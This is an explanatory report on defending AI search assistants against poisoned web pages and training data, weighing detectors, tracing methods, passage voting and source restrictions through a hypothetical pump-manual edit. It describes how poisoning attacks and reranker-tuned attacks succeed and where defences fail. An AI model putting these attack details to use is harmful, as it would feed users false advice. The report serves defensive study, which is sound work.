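Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, looked for signs that several passages were pushing the model towards the same answer. Their method, TRACE, has two steps:

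1. It measures how strongly each word in a passage affects the model's probability of writing "Yes, the answer is:". It keeps influential phrases that occur in at least four of the five retrieved passages.
2. It repeats the measurement with each of those phrases as the target. If the same influential words occur in at least three passages, it raises an alarm.

With these settings, TRACE detected about 88% of PoisonedRAG attacks and raised false alarms on 13% of clean questions. If an assistant answers 10,000 questions a day and ten of them are poisoned, TRACE would raise about nine correct alarms and 1,300 false ones.

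TRACE can also raise false alarms when true passages agree. The researchers assembled 17 sets of clean passages in which at least three supported the correct answer, and the false-alarm rate rose to 39%. TRACE can't detect a single poisoned passage, because nothing in it recurs in the other passages. The altered pump manual would raise no alarm unless other sites had copied it. TRACE also requires access to the model's internal calculations, so outsiders can't run it on a closed commercial assistant.

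### Comparing answers with clean reports and known facts

An assessor can also examine the finished answer. Zhang and colleagues compared each successfully poisoned report with the one the same agent wrote for the same question without poison, using a standard measure of similarity in meaning on which identical texts score 1. The poisoned reports averaged 0.86 to 0.89, depending on the agent, while pairs of clean reports on the same topic averaged 0.72 to 0.80.

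The paired clean reports answered different questions, so this comparison is less strict than one using two clean reports on the same question. Still, the result shows that a detector for unusual reports would be unlikely to flag a poisoned one. Co-STORM's reports average about 550 words, so one added recommendation barely changes the overall meaning. In practice, an assessor also may not have a report known to be clean for comparison.

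Comparing individual claims with reliable reference data is more promising. Alber and colleagues screened answers using biomedical knowledge graphs, databases that store facts as links between items, such as a drug and the disease it treats. Artsi and colleagues report that this screen caught 91.9% of harmful answers (its recall) and that 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful (its precision).

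Precision depends on how common harmful answers are. If half of the test answers had been harmful, these figures would mean the screen wrongly flagged about 21% of the harmless ones. At that rate, in a hospital where one answer in 100 is harmful, only about 4% of the screen's flags would be correct. A doctor who sees mostly false alarms may soon start ignoring all the flags.

The screen works whether the error came from training or from retrieval, because it checks only the answer. But it needs a field where experts maintain a structured, current record of the facts. Medicine has such databases, and *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* recommends checking outputs against them. No such database covers the Veldane, although its manufacturer could publish a table of service intervals. Even in medicine, the screen could flag a true claim that is too new to be in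 the database.

### Comparing answers with and without retrieval

The third filter in *TRIS* works like the earlier test with search on and off, but checks each passage separately. The model first answers the question without any passages. It then summarises each passage's claim and judges whether it fits that answer. The filter drops a passage only if it strongly contradicts the answer and there is no sign of a genuine update. If the judgement is uncertain, the passage stays.

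Munir and colleagues tested this on the reworded attacks that had got past the simpler filter, using GPT-3.5-turbo. On one question set, it cut the attack's success rate from 32% to 15% and raised the share of correct answers from 43% to 61%. It also added 16 to 19 seconds per question.

Those runs also used another filter, which groups the passages by similarity and keeps only the largest group. On its own, the comparison with the model's answer did not help against the original attack, which succeeded 68% of the time with the comparison and 67% without any defence.

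This method can't work when the model doesn't know the answer. The researchers asked ten questions about events after the model's training data ended, and the filter left every passage in place for all ten. This avoided false alarms, but the filter would probably let the false pump manual through too. If the model had trained on the same false manual, its own answer would match the poisoned passage.

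### Tracing an answer to the passages that caused it

The simplest way to find which text caused a reported wrong answer is to remove one passage at a time. *RAGuard* (2026) has the model answer with all the retrieved documents, then again with each document left out in turn. If the answer changes from 4,000 to "I don't know" only when the manual is missing, the manual was probably the source.

Checking ten passages by removing one at a time takes 11 answers instead of one. It can also fail if another site has copied the false manual, because removing either copy leaves the other. An assessor should therefore also remove matching passages together. The researchers hadn't yet tested their system against attacks such as PoisonedRAG, and they name that testing as the most important next step.

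A search may also return only some of the poisoned texts in a database. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for finding the rest. It ranks the stored texts by similarity to the question, splits them into groups and has the model answer from one group at a time. It stops when enough groups no longer produce the wrong answer. It then scores each remaining text on how close the search system places it to the question, how well its meaning matches the question, and how much it pushes the model towards the wrong answer. It averages the three scores and separates the texts into suspicious and ordinary ones.

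The researchers tested this method on 15 attacks and seven datasets, one of them with 16.7 million texts, and it outperformed the eight existing methods they compared it with. It works without access to the model's parameters but needs access to the database, so a company can use it on its own files but not on the whole web.

Once the assessor finds the right document, they still have a long manual to check. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) describes a system that narrows the search to the responsible words. The system saves the exact passages the model received, then hides parts of them and has the model answer again. If hiding "4,000" changes the answer, it is the likely cause. In tests with five kinds of attack and six models, the system had the best balance between finding the responsible words and not marking too many others. A developer who didn't save the passages can't do this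 reliably, since a new search may return different ones.

None of these methods can show whether the text they find is false. If the manual still gave the correct 400 hours, the same test would identify "400" as the source of the answer. Tracing an answer to training documents this way is also impractical, because the model would have to be retrained for each document left out.

### Reading a model's internal activity

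A model's internal calculations might show that something is wrong even when its answer sounds normal. Ren and colleagues measured attention, which is how much each word of an answer draws on each part of the text the model has read. They calculated the average attention per token for each retrieved document, then the entropy of these averages. The entropy is 2.3 bits if five documents receive equal attention, but 1.1 bits if one receives 80% and the other four receive 5% each.

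Entropy was lower when two of the five documents were PoisonedRAG texts, because the model concentrated on them. The poisoned answers were also more confident than the clean ones. The researchers trained a simple classifier, D-SCAN, on measures of attention. They compared it with RevPRAG, an earlier detector that uses activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. The table gives AUROC on three question sets:

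| Detector | 2Wiki | HotpotQA | Musique |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-SCAN, ten answers per question | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| D-SCAN, one answer per question | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| RevPRAG | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.74 |

These are the best detection scores in this comparison, but they may not hold for the pump. The questions in all three sets require information from several documents, so a model answering from clean text would tend to spread its attention across them. Only the manual contains the answer about the Veldane's seal, so the model would probably concentrate its attention on the manual both before and after the edit. The researchers also tested only one kind of attack, with equal numbers of clean and poisoned examples.

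A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations to predict something about the model, such as whether its answer is correct. Zhou, Medina and Chawla trained several kinds of probes on three models and three question sets, and the probes had AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.83. The probes mostly did better than measures of confidence. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, for example, the best probe for Qwen2.5-7B had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.59 for token probabilities.

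That comparison used ordinary questions without retrieved passages, so it doesn't show how well probes detect poisoned answers. A probe can help when a model gives a wrong answer but its activations still contain signs of the right one. If the model has learned the false fact, as in the experiments by Slocum and colleagues, those signs may be gone.

It is also hard to check whether a probe has correctly read what a model believes. Researchers can plant a false fact through training to try to create a test case with a known answer. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that they must then establish whether the model really believes the fact, using much the same methods as for any other belief. The model might only be acting as if the fact were true, or might believe it in some contexts and not in others.

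Comparing a model's activations before and after training can reveal what the training was about. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports this for models trained on false facts, including a false claim about the approval of a drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease.

The traces became weaker when the researchers used fewer documents or mixed in unrelated text, although the models were then also less likely to treat the false facts as true. Web poisoning involves far fewer documents, mixed into much more unrelated text. An assessor would also need a version of the model from just before it was trained on the poisoned pages, which developers rarely provide. The method is therefore better suited to a company that fine-tunes its own model on a small set of documents than to someone checking a commercial assistant.

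### An audit of one fact

For a single important fact, an assessor can combine the simpler checks without any special detector. Suppose a farm supplier wants to use an assistant for maintenance advice, and a seal that fails in use could destroy a customer's pump. The audit has four steps:

1. Get the correct seal life from a source outside the editable web, such as the printed manual or the manufacturer's engineers.
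2. Ask the assistant 30 times with search off, using several wordings and a new conversation each time. Do the same for a similar pump as a control.
3. Ask 30 times with search on, and save every passage the model receives.
4. If answers with search on are wrong, repeat the question with the saved passages but without the suspected one. Then put the passage back with a third figure, such as 700 hours. If the answer becomes 700, the model is taking the number from that passage.

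Thirty attempts are enough to find a frequent error but not a rare one. If the assistant gives the false figure 10% of the time, the chance of missing it in all 30 attempts is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. Finding an error that occurs 1% of the time with similar reliability takes about 300 attempts. More attempts also can't detect an edit that somebody makes to a page the next day, so the supplier should repeat the third step regularly.

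The outcomes point to different causes:

| Search off | Search on | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | No sign of poisoning on this fact at the time of the test |
| Correct or unsure | False | The retrieved text is the likely cause, and step 4 can identify the passage |
| False | Correct | The model has learned the false figure or is guessing, and retrieval corrects it |
| False | False | Training, retrieval or both may be responsible |
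| Unsure | Unsure | The assistant has no usable source for this fact |

When the answers are false with search off, the assessor needs the comparison with an older model and a control claim to tell whether the model learned the false figure or guessed it. If the developer has published the training data, as the makers of Olmo 3 have, the assessor can also search it for the figure. Finding it there makes training a plausible cause but doesn't prove it, since a model can be trained on a page without learning the number on it.

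When the answers are false with search on, step 4 helps to tell the two routes apart. If the answer stays at 4,000 after the assessor changes the passage to 700, the model is probably relying on its training or on another passage with the false figure. In that case, correcting the manual alone would not fix the answer.

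## Reducing exposure and what each measure costs

An audit catches one false figure at a time. Site owners, dataset builders, model developers and the operators of search assistants can all make such errors rarer, but their measures slow down answers or discard some true text. Few of these measures help when only one page covers the subject, as with the Veldane.

### Site owners

The wiki's owner can stop the false figure for seal life at the earliest point, by having someone approve each edit before readers and crawlers see it. The drawback is delay, which averages more than a day on German Wikipedia. Nobody has measured how many planted falsehoods such reviewers catch.

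A less restrictive version locks only the values that could cause damage if they were wrong. The pump wiki could restrict the table of service intervals to a few trusted editors and leave everything else open. An attacker could still write "4,000 hours" elsewhere on the page, but that would contradict the table, and a careful reader might notice.

Graf and colleagues suggest that site owners require accounts for commenting, limit how fast people can post, and use moderation tools that flag repetitive comments. Most pages with comments run on WordPress, so a change to its default settings could protect many sites at once. These controls mainly hinder attacks that need volume, such as getting 250 comments into a training collection, which requires posting on thousands of pages. They do less to stop someone who wants a search assistant to find a single forum post, because that takes only one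 account.

Human moderators are the main defence against that single post. Zhang and colleagues report that a Reddit community for medical supplements changed its moderation after realising it was a target. They didn't measure how long planted posts survive moderation, so the effect of the change is unknown.

A manufacturer can also publish the correct figure on a page that crawlers can read. Blocking AI crawlers from its manual may leave the wiki as the only source. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) cites a benchmark of 13 attacks and seven defences in which attacks became less effective as the collection of documents grew. One official page about the Veldane wouldn't guarantee a correct answer, but it would give the assistant a true figure to compare with the false one.

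### Slower or less predictable Wikipedia snapshots

Wikipedia could also change how it makes the snapshots that developers train on. The paper that gave the 6.5% estimate for timed edits proposes two ways to do this.

One measure is to copy the articles in random order, so that an attacker can't predict when a particular article will be copied. Editors of English Wikipedia took about 2.5 hours on average to undo vandalism. If the copying took 24 hours, an edit that stood for 2.5 hours would have about a 10% chance (2.5/24) of getting into the snapshot. Without random order, an attacker could time an edit to within about an hour of the copy, and 32% of undone edits stood for longer than that. The 10% should therefore be compared with this 32% rather than with the deliberately cautious 6.5%. An attacker could get round random order by restoring the edit from new accounts each time someone undid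 it.

The other proposal is to hold each copy back and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Extending the time for corrections from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%, so a fifth as many bad edits would remain. Only trusted editors' changes should count, because an attacker could otherwise use the delay to remove true text.

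A day's delay matters little when snapshots appear once a month. The 90% figure is for English Wikipedia; across all of Wikimedia's wikis, the share after two days was only 55%, so quieter wikis would probably benefit less. Edits that nobody notices would get past both measures.

### Dataset builders

Graf and colleagues propose three changes to the way builders process web pages, but nobody has tested them against poisoning.

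The simplest measure is to separate comments from the rest of the page, which lets a builder delete them or filter them more strictly. Deletion would block most planted comments wherever the software can recognise a comment section. It would also remove useful comments, such as an owner's warning that the seal really fails after 400 hours, and nearly all of a support forum page. An attacker could avoid the measure by editing the main text of a wiki.

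A builder could also train on fewer of the pages that anyone can edit. In the earlier example, 12 statements gave the seal life as 4,000 hours and three gave it as 400, so the idealised model gave the false figure of 4,000 a probability of 80%. Suppose the 12 are on open pages and the three are on the manufacturer's pages. If the builder samples open pages one-tenth as often, the 12 statements count as 1.2, and the probability falls to 1.2/4.2, or 29%.

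If the manufacturer's pages don't exist, the result is 1.2/1.2, or 100%, so the idealised model is still certain of the false figure. A real model may not learn a fact it sees so rarely, and would then be guessing. The weighting works better against an attack that needs a fixed number of documents. To get 250 poisoned comments past it, an attacker would have to post on about 63,000 pages with comments instead of 6,300.

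Giving less weight to pages that anyone can edit also reduces the weight of true statements on them. If a manufacturer's page is out of date and a wiki is right, the weighting makes the model less accurate.

The third proposal is to compare versions of a page from different crawls and treat new text from users as riskier. The pump edit would stand out, because a page that listed 400 hours in March lists 4,000 in September and has otherwise hardly changed. But most changes to web pages are harmless, and builders can't check them all. They could keep the older version whenever they are unsure, but they would then also keep errors that the site has since corrected. The comparison can't help with a page that was already false at the first crawl.

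### Model developers

A developer who knows about a falsehood can train the model against it, as Souly and colleagues did with the language switch they had planted, but this is practical only for a few cases.

Developers can also train the search model, which picks the passages the assistant reads. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, describes training it on poisoned documents and on passages that closely resemble good results but aren't. Munir and colleagues object that such training is expensive, has to be repeated as new attacks appear, and isn't possible for a company that rents its search model. The training would also do little about the pump manual, which was a good result before somebody changed a digit and still looks like one.

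For narrow facts such as service intervals, a developer could train the assistant to rely on retrieved pages instead of its memory, and to tell the user when it finds none. This would make the assistant more exposed to false pages, but an operator can remove a page from a search index much faster than a developer can retrain a model.

### Blocking or down-weighting editable sources

The operator of a search assistant can simply refuse to read pages that outsiders can change. Zhang and colleagues tested this on one agent, Co-STORM, by blocking eight platforms, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. This necessarily stops their attack on those platforms, so the test measured the cost. They ran all 176 questions with and without the block:

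| Average per report | All sources | Eight platforms blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Pages retrieved | 12.5 | 10.2 |
| Citations | 14.9 | 12.9 |
| Length in words | 547 | 514 |
| Quality score, from 1 to 5 | 4.30 | 4.26 |
| Diversity of sources | 0.604 | 0.585 |

The agent didn't search more to replace the lost pages, yet its quality score fell by only 0.04 points. A language model scored the reports for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth. Zhang and colleagues doubt that the scores capture what was lost, because they mostly reflect how well the agent's own model writes. The diversity measure also partly misses what distinguishes forum posts, such as first-hand experience. The paper's abstract says that blocking "degrades the quality of generated reports", but such a small drop is weak evidence for that. A better test would use questions that only forum users have answered, and check whether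 the agent still answers them correctly.

The result also may not apply to other agents. OmniThink retrieves only about six pages per question, and 23% of them are on these platforms, so it has fewer other pages to draw on.

A fixed list of platforms also misses many editable pages. The pump wiki isn't on the list of eight, so this block would keep the false manual and discard the Reddit thread where an owner gives the right figure.

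Weighting cited pages is a milder measure than blocking them. *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines* (Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible basis for the weights. It classifies each cited page by how hard it is to publish there, using the page's address and domain registration. Two AI models classify the pages, and a person settles disagreements. The paper applies this method to 4,200 answers to political questions from assistants based on GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

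About 30% of the citations were to pages where anyone can publish after registering, so weighting heavily against such pages would affect many answers. The effect would also depend on the subject. Political parties' own websites supplied 60–65% of the citations for Japan but only 25–45% for the United States, where an assistant would have less official text to rely on. The answers also followed the easily published pages less closely than the others, so losing those pages might matter less than one would expect from their share of citations. The study measured citations and didn't test the effect of weighting against any pages.

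*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) describes a way to use such a ranking. The system marks every pair of documents that contradict each other, then looks for the largest set without a contradiction. In the paper's example, two of five documents are corrupt, and documents 1, 2 and 3 tie with documents 1, 2 and 5 for the largest set. The reliability ranking favours the first. An attacker could get round this by planting text on a highly ranked site, such as a manufacturer's support forum.

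### Letting the passages vote

An operator can also keep all the sources and limit how much any one of them can do. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, developed RobustRAG, which answers from each passage separately and then combines the answers. One version works like this:

1. The model reads one passage at a time and either answers the question or says that it doesn't know.
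2. Software extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one.
3. It discards keywords that appear in too few answers.
4. The model writes the final answer from the remaining keywords, without seeing the passages again.

A false passage can therefore corrupt only its own answer, however persuasive it is. The table shows how a simple majority vote would decide the Veldane's seal life:

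| Ten pages returned by the search | Votes for 400 | Votes for 4,000 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent sources, one of them false | 9 | 1 | 400 |
| The same false page on six sites, plus four true pages | 4 | 6 | 4,000 |
| The false manual, plus nine pages that don't give a seal life | 0 | 1 | 4,000 |

RobustRAG's keyword rule has the same weakness. If *n* passages produce an answer, a keyword must appear in at least min(0.2 × *n*, 3) of them. In the top row *n* is 10, so the threshold is 2 and the software discards "4,000". In the middle row both figures pass, and the model has to choose between them. In the bottom row *n* is 1, so the threshold is 0.2 and "4,000" passes alone.

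An operator could require at least two independent pages before the assistant answers. The assistant would then withhold the false figure, but if the manual were correct, it would also withhold the true one.

RobustRAG comes with a mathematical guarantee for some questions. In a simple vote where an attacker can add at most *k*′ passages, the added passages can't change the result if the leading answer among the honest passages is ahead by more than *k*′ votes. Nine honest votes for 400 are therefore safe against one false passage. But if only one honest page gives the seal life, the lead is only one vote, and the guarantee doesn't cover even one false passage. Xiang and colleagues say the problem can be solved only when useful honest passages outnumber malicious ones.

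In a majority vote among pages, editing a page does more damage than adding one, because it also removes a true vote. If three pages correctly give 400 hours, an attacker would have to add four false pages to win the vote, but would only have to edit two of the original three.

With one malicious passage among ten, the researchers could guarantee a correct answer to 69–71% of multiple-choice questions but only 26–38% of questions with short written answers. These figures hold whatever the attacker writes. Against PoisonedRAG texts, the attack's success on short-answer questions fell from 37–80% to 3–15%. The guaranteed share fell as the number of malicious passages rose, reaching zero at five out of ten.

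Accuracy without an attack changed little in most tests, though it dropped by seven points in one. Answers took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long. The increase was less than tenfold because reading one passage is much quicker than reading ten.

Isolating the passages works less well when an answer has to combine facts from several pages. When Munir and colleagues tested their own simplified version of RobustRAG on such questions, it answered 5% correctly. With a different threshold it reached about 67%, but that test had only 30 questions. Operators therefore have to tune the system on their own questions before relying on it.

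### Newer defences, and attacks that still succeed

An assistant can stop copies from winning a vote by counting repeated text only once. *ANTIDOTE* (2026) does something similar for product recommendations by merging claims that recur across reviews. If an assistant counted the six copies of the false manual as one source, the true figure would win by four votes to one. But the software has to distinguish copying from agreement. If it also merged the four pages that say "400 hours", the vote would be tied at one each. An attacker could also reword each copy to make it look independent.

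*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) combines passages before the model answers. It converts each passage into numbers that represent its meaning, then compares many small combinations of passages. It looks for the tightest cluster that contains more than half of the combinations and uses the combination at its centre. On one question set, with 20% of the retrieved passages poisoned, the attack succeeded 1% of the time and accuracy was 71%.

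The guarantee requires more than half of the combinations to be clean, which is stricter than requiring more than half of the passages to be clean. For example, ten passages form 45 pairs. If two passages are poisoned, 28 pairs are clean, which is a majority. If three are poisoned, only 21 pairs are clean, so the guarantee fails even though seven of the ten passages are clean.

The guarantee also covers only how far the combined meaning can shift, not whether the answer is correct. Two manuals that differ only in "400" and "4,000" would probably have very similar numerical representations, so the answer could contain the error even if the shift is small. Tan and colleagues argue that poisoning more passages would be too expensive for an attacker. Their argument is reasonable for a subject with many sources, but not for one with a single manual.

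Munir and colleagues' TRIS is much faster in its default form, taking about 0.35 seconds per answer, because it leaves out the slow comparison with the model's own answer. The two remaining filters together reduced the success rate of ordinary PoisonedRAG attacks from 67% to 3%, 87% to 14% and 64% to 4% on three question sets. On the second set, whose questions need several passages, accuracy was 58%, compared with 74% without any attack. The operator would also need the slow comparison to defend against reworded attacks.

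Yang and colleagues' attack on rerankers shows what happens when poison fills most of the context. Yang and colleagues tested it against RobustRAG and TrustRAG, an earlier defence that filters passages partly by comparing them with the model's own knowledge. All the systems in the table had a reranker, and the percentages are the share of questions that received the false answer:

| Attack | No further defence | RobustRAG | TrustRAG |
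|---|---|---|---|
| Plain false text | 27.6% | 24.0% | 19.8% |
| PoisonedRAG | 34.8% | 28.8% | 21.8% |
| New attack, tuned on the reranker | 72.2% | 69.2% | 48.0% |
| Seconds per question | 2.0 | 15.2 | 10.1 |

RobustRAG barely affected the new attack, but this doesn't disprove its guarantee, because an average of about 4.2 of the five passages that reached the model were poisoned, which already gave the poisoned passages a majority. RobustRAG also took longer to run than in the original tests, at more than seven times the undefended system's time.

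TrustRAG did better, and for plain false text it also raised the share of correct answers from 30% to 43%. Its use of the model's own knowledge probably wouldn't help with the Veldane.

### Users

A user can't change the training data or the search, but they can open the cited page, check who can edit it and, on a wiki, look through the page history for recent changes. This takes a minute or two, so it makes sense for answers that could cost money or harm someone. It doesn't work when the assistant gives no source.

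Asking sceptically is less useful. In the live trial by Guerra and colleagues, it made warnings more common, but the false pages turned up about as often. A second assistant may just retrieve the same manual. The farmer would do better to phone the manufacturer on a number from the printed manual, since scammers have also planted false numbers in assistants' answers.

### Choosing measures for three settings

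A measure that is practical for one assistant can be impractical for another. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, answering from each passage separately added about 0.8 seconds per short question with a 7-billion-parameter model on one graphics processor. The table applies that figure to three invented workloads. The larger models behind most commercial assistants would need more processors.

| Assistant | What a strict list of approved sources would lose | Extra processor time for separate answers |
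|---|---|---|
| Medical, 10,000 questions a day | Subjects that doctors have barely studied | About 2 hours a day |
| Coding, 1 million questions a day | Users' workarounds and reports of faults | About 220 hours a day |
| General search, 1 billion questions a day | Much local advice and experience with products | About 220,000 hours a day, or 9,000 processors running constantly |

For a medical assistant, the best choice is a collection of approved sources that outsiders can't edit, with answers drawn separately from each passage. Voting among those answers can work for common treatments because they have many independent sources, and waiting several extra seconds is acceptable when a wrong dose could injure someone. If no approved source covers a subject, the assistant should say so. Open search is most dangerous on those subjects, as the fictitious supplement in Zhang and colleagues' test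 suggests.

The approved list doesn't remove falsehoods that the model learned in training, so the operator should have the assistant answer only from the retrieved text and should separately test the facts where an error would be most dangerous.

Voting is less useful for a coding assistant, because often only one official page describes a function. The operator should read documentation from the vendor's repository, use only versions that a maintainer has approved, and keep user notes out of the official text. Waiting a few days before accepting a new version would give the vendor time to notice a bad edit, but the assistant's advice would be slightly outdated.

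The assistant should also check every package name against a list of packages the programmer's company has approved. This would stop the fake packages in the experiments by Ye and colleagues, however convincing the documentation was. Programmers would have to wait for approval before using a new package, and the list wouldn't protect them if an approved package became malicious.

The closest evidence on restricting a coding assistant's sources comes from AI agents that look for security weaknesses. *Poisoned Playbooks* concludes that limiting these agents to established sources is often the strongest practical defence. This restriction may be entirely acceptable for a famous flaw such as Log4Shell, which many people have documented. For an obscure component, the established sources may contain nothing, which would leave the agent without the outside knowledge that made it useful. Having the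 agent compare several sources also greatly reduced the influence of false write-ups, but only where a correct document existed.

A general search assistant that used only approved sources would fail at many of the questions people ask it. It can use a reranker and give editable pages less weight on every question, and keep the slower checks for answers that could do serious harm, such as medicine doses and banks' telephone numbers. It should count copies of a page as one source. When only one source remains and anyone can edit it, the assistant should say so next to the answer. The farmer would still read "4,000 hours", but would also learn that the figure comes from a single wiki page that anyone can change, and so would have good reason to call the manufacturer before running the pump that long.
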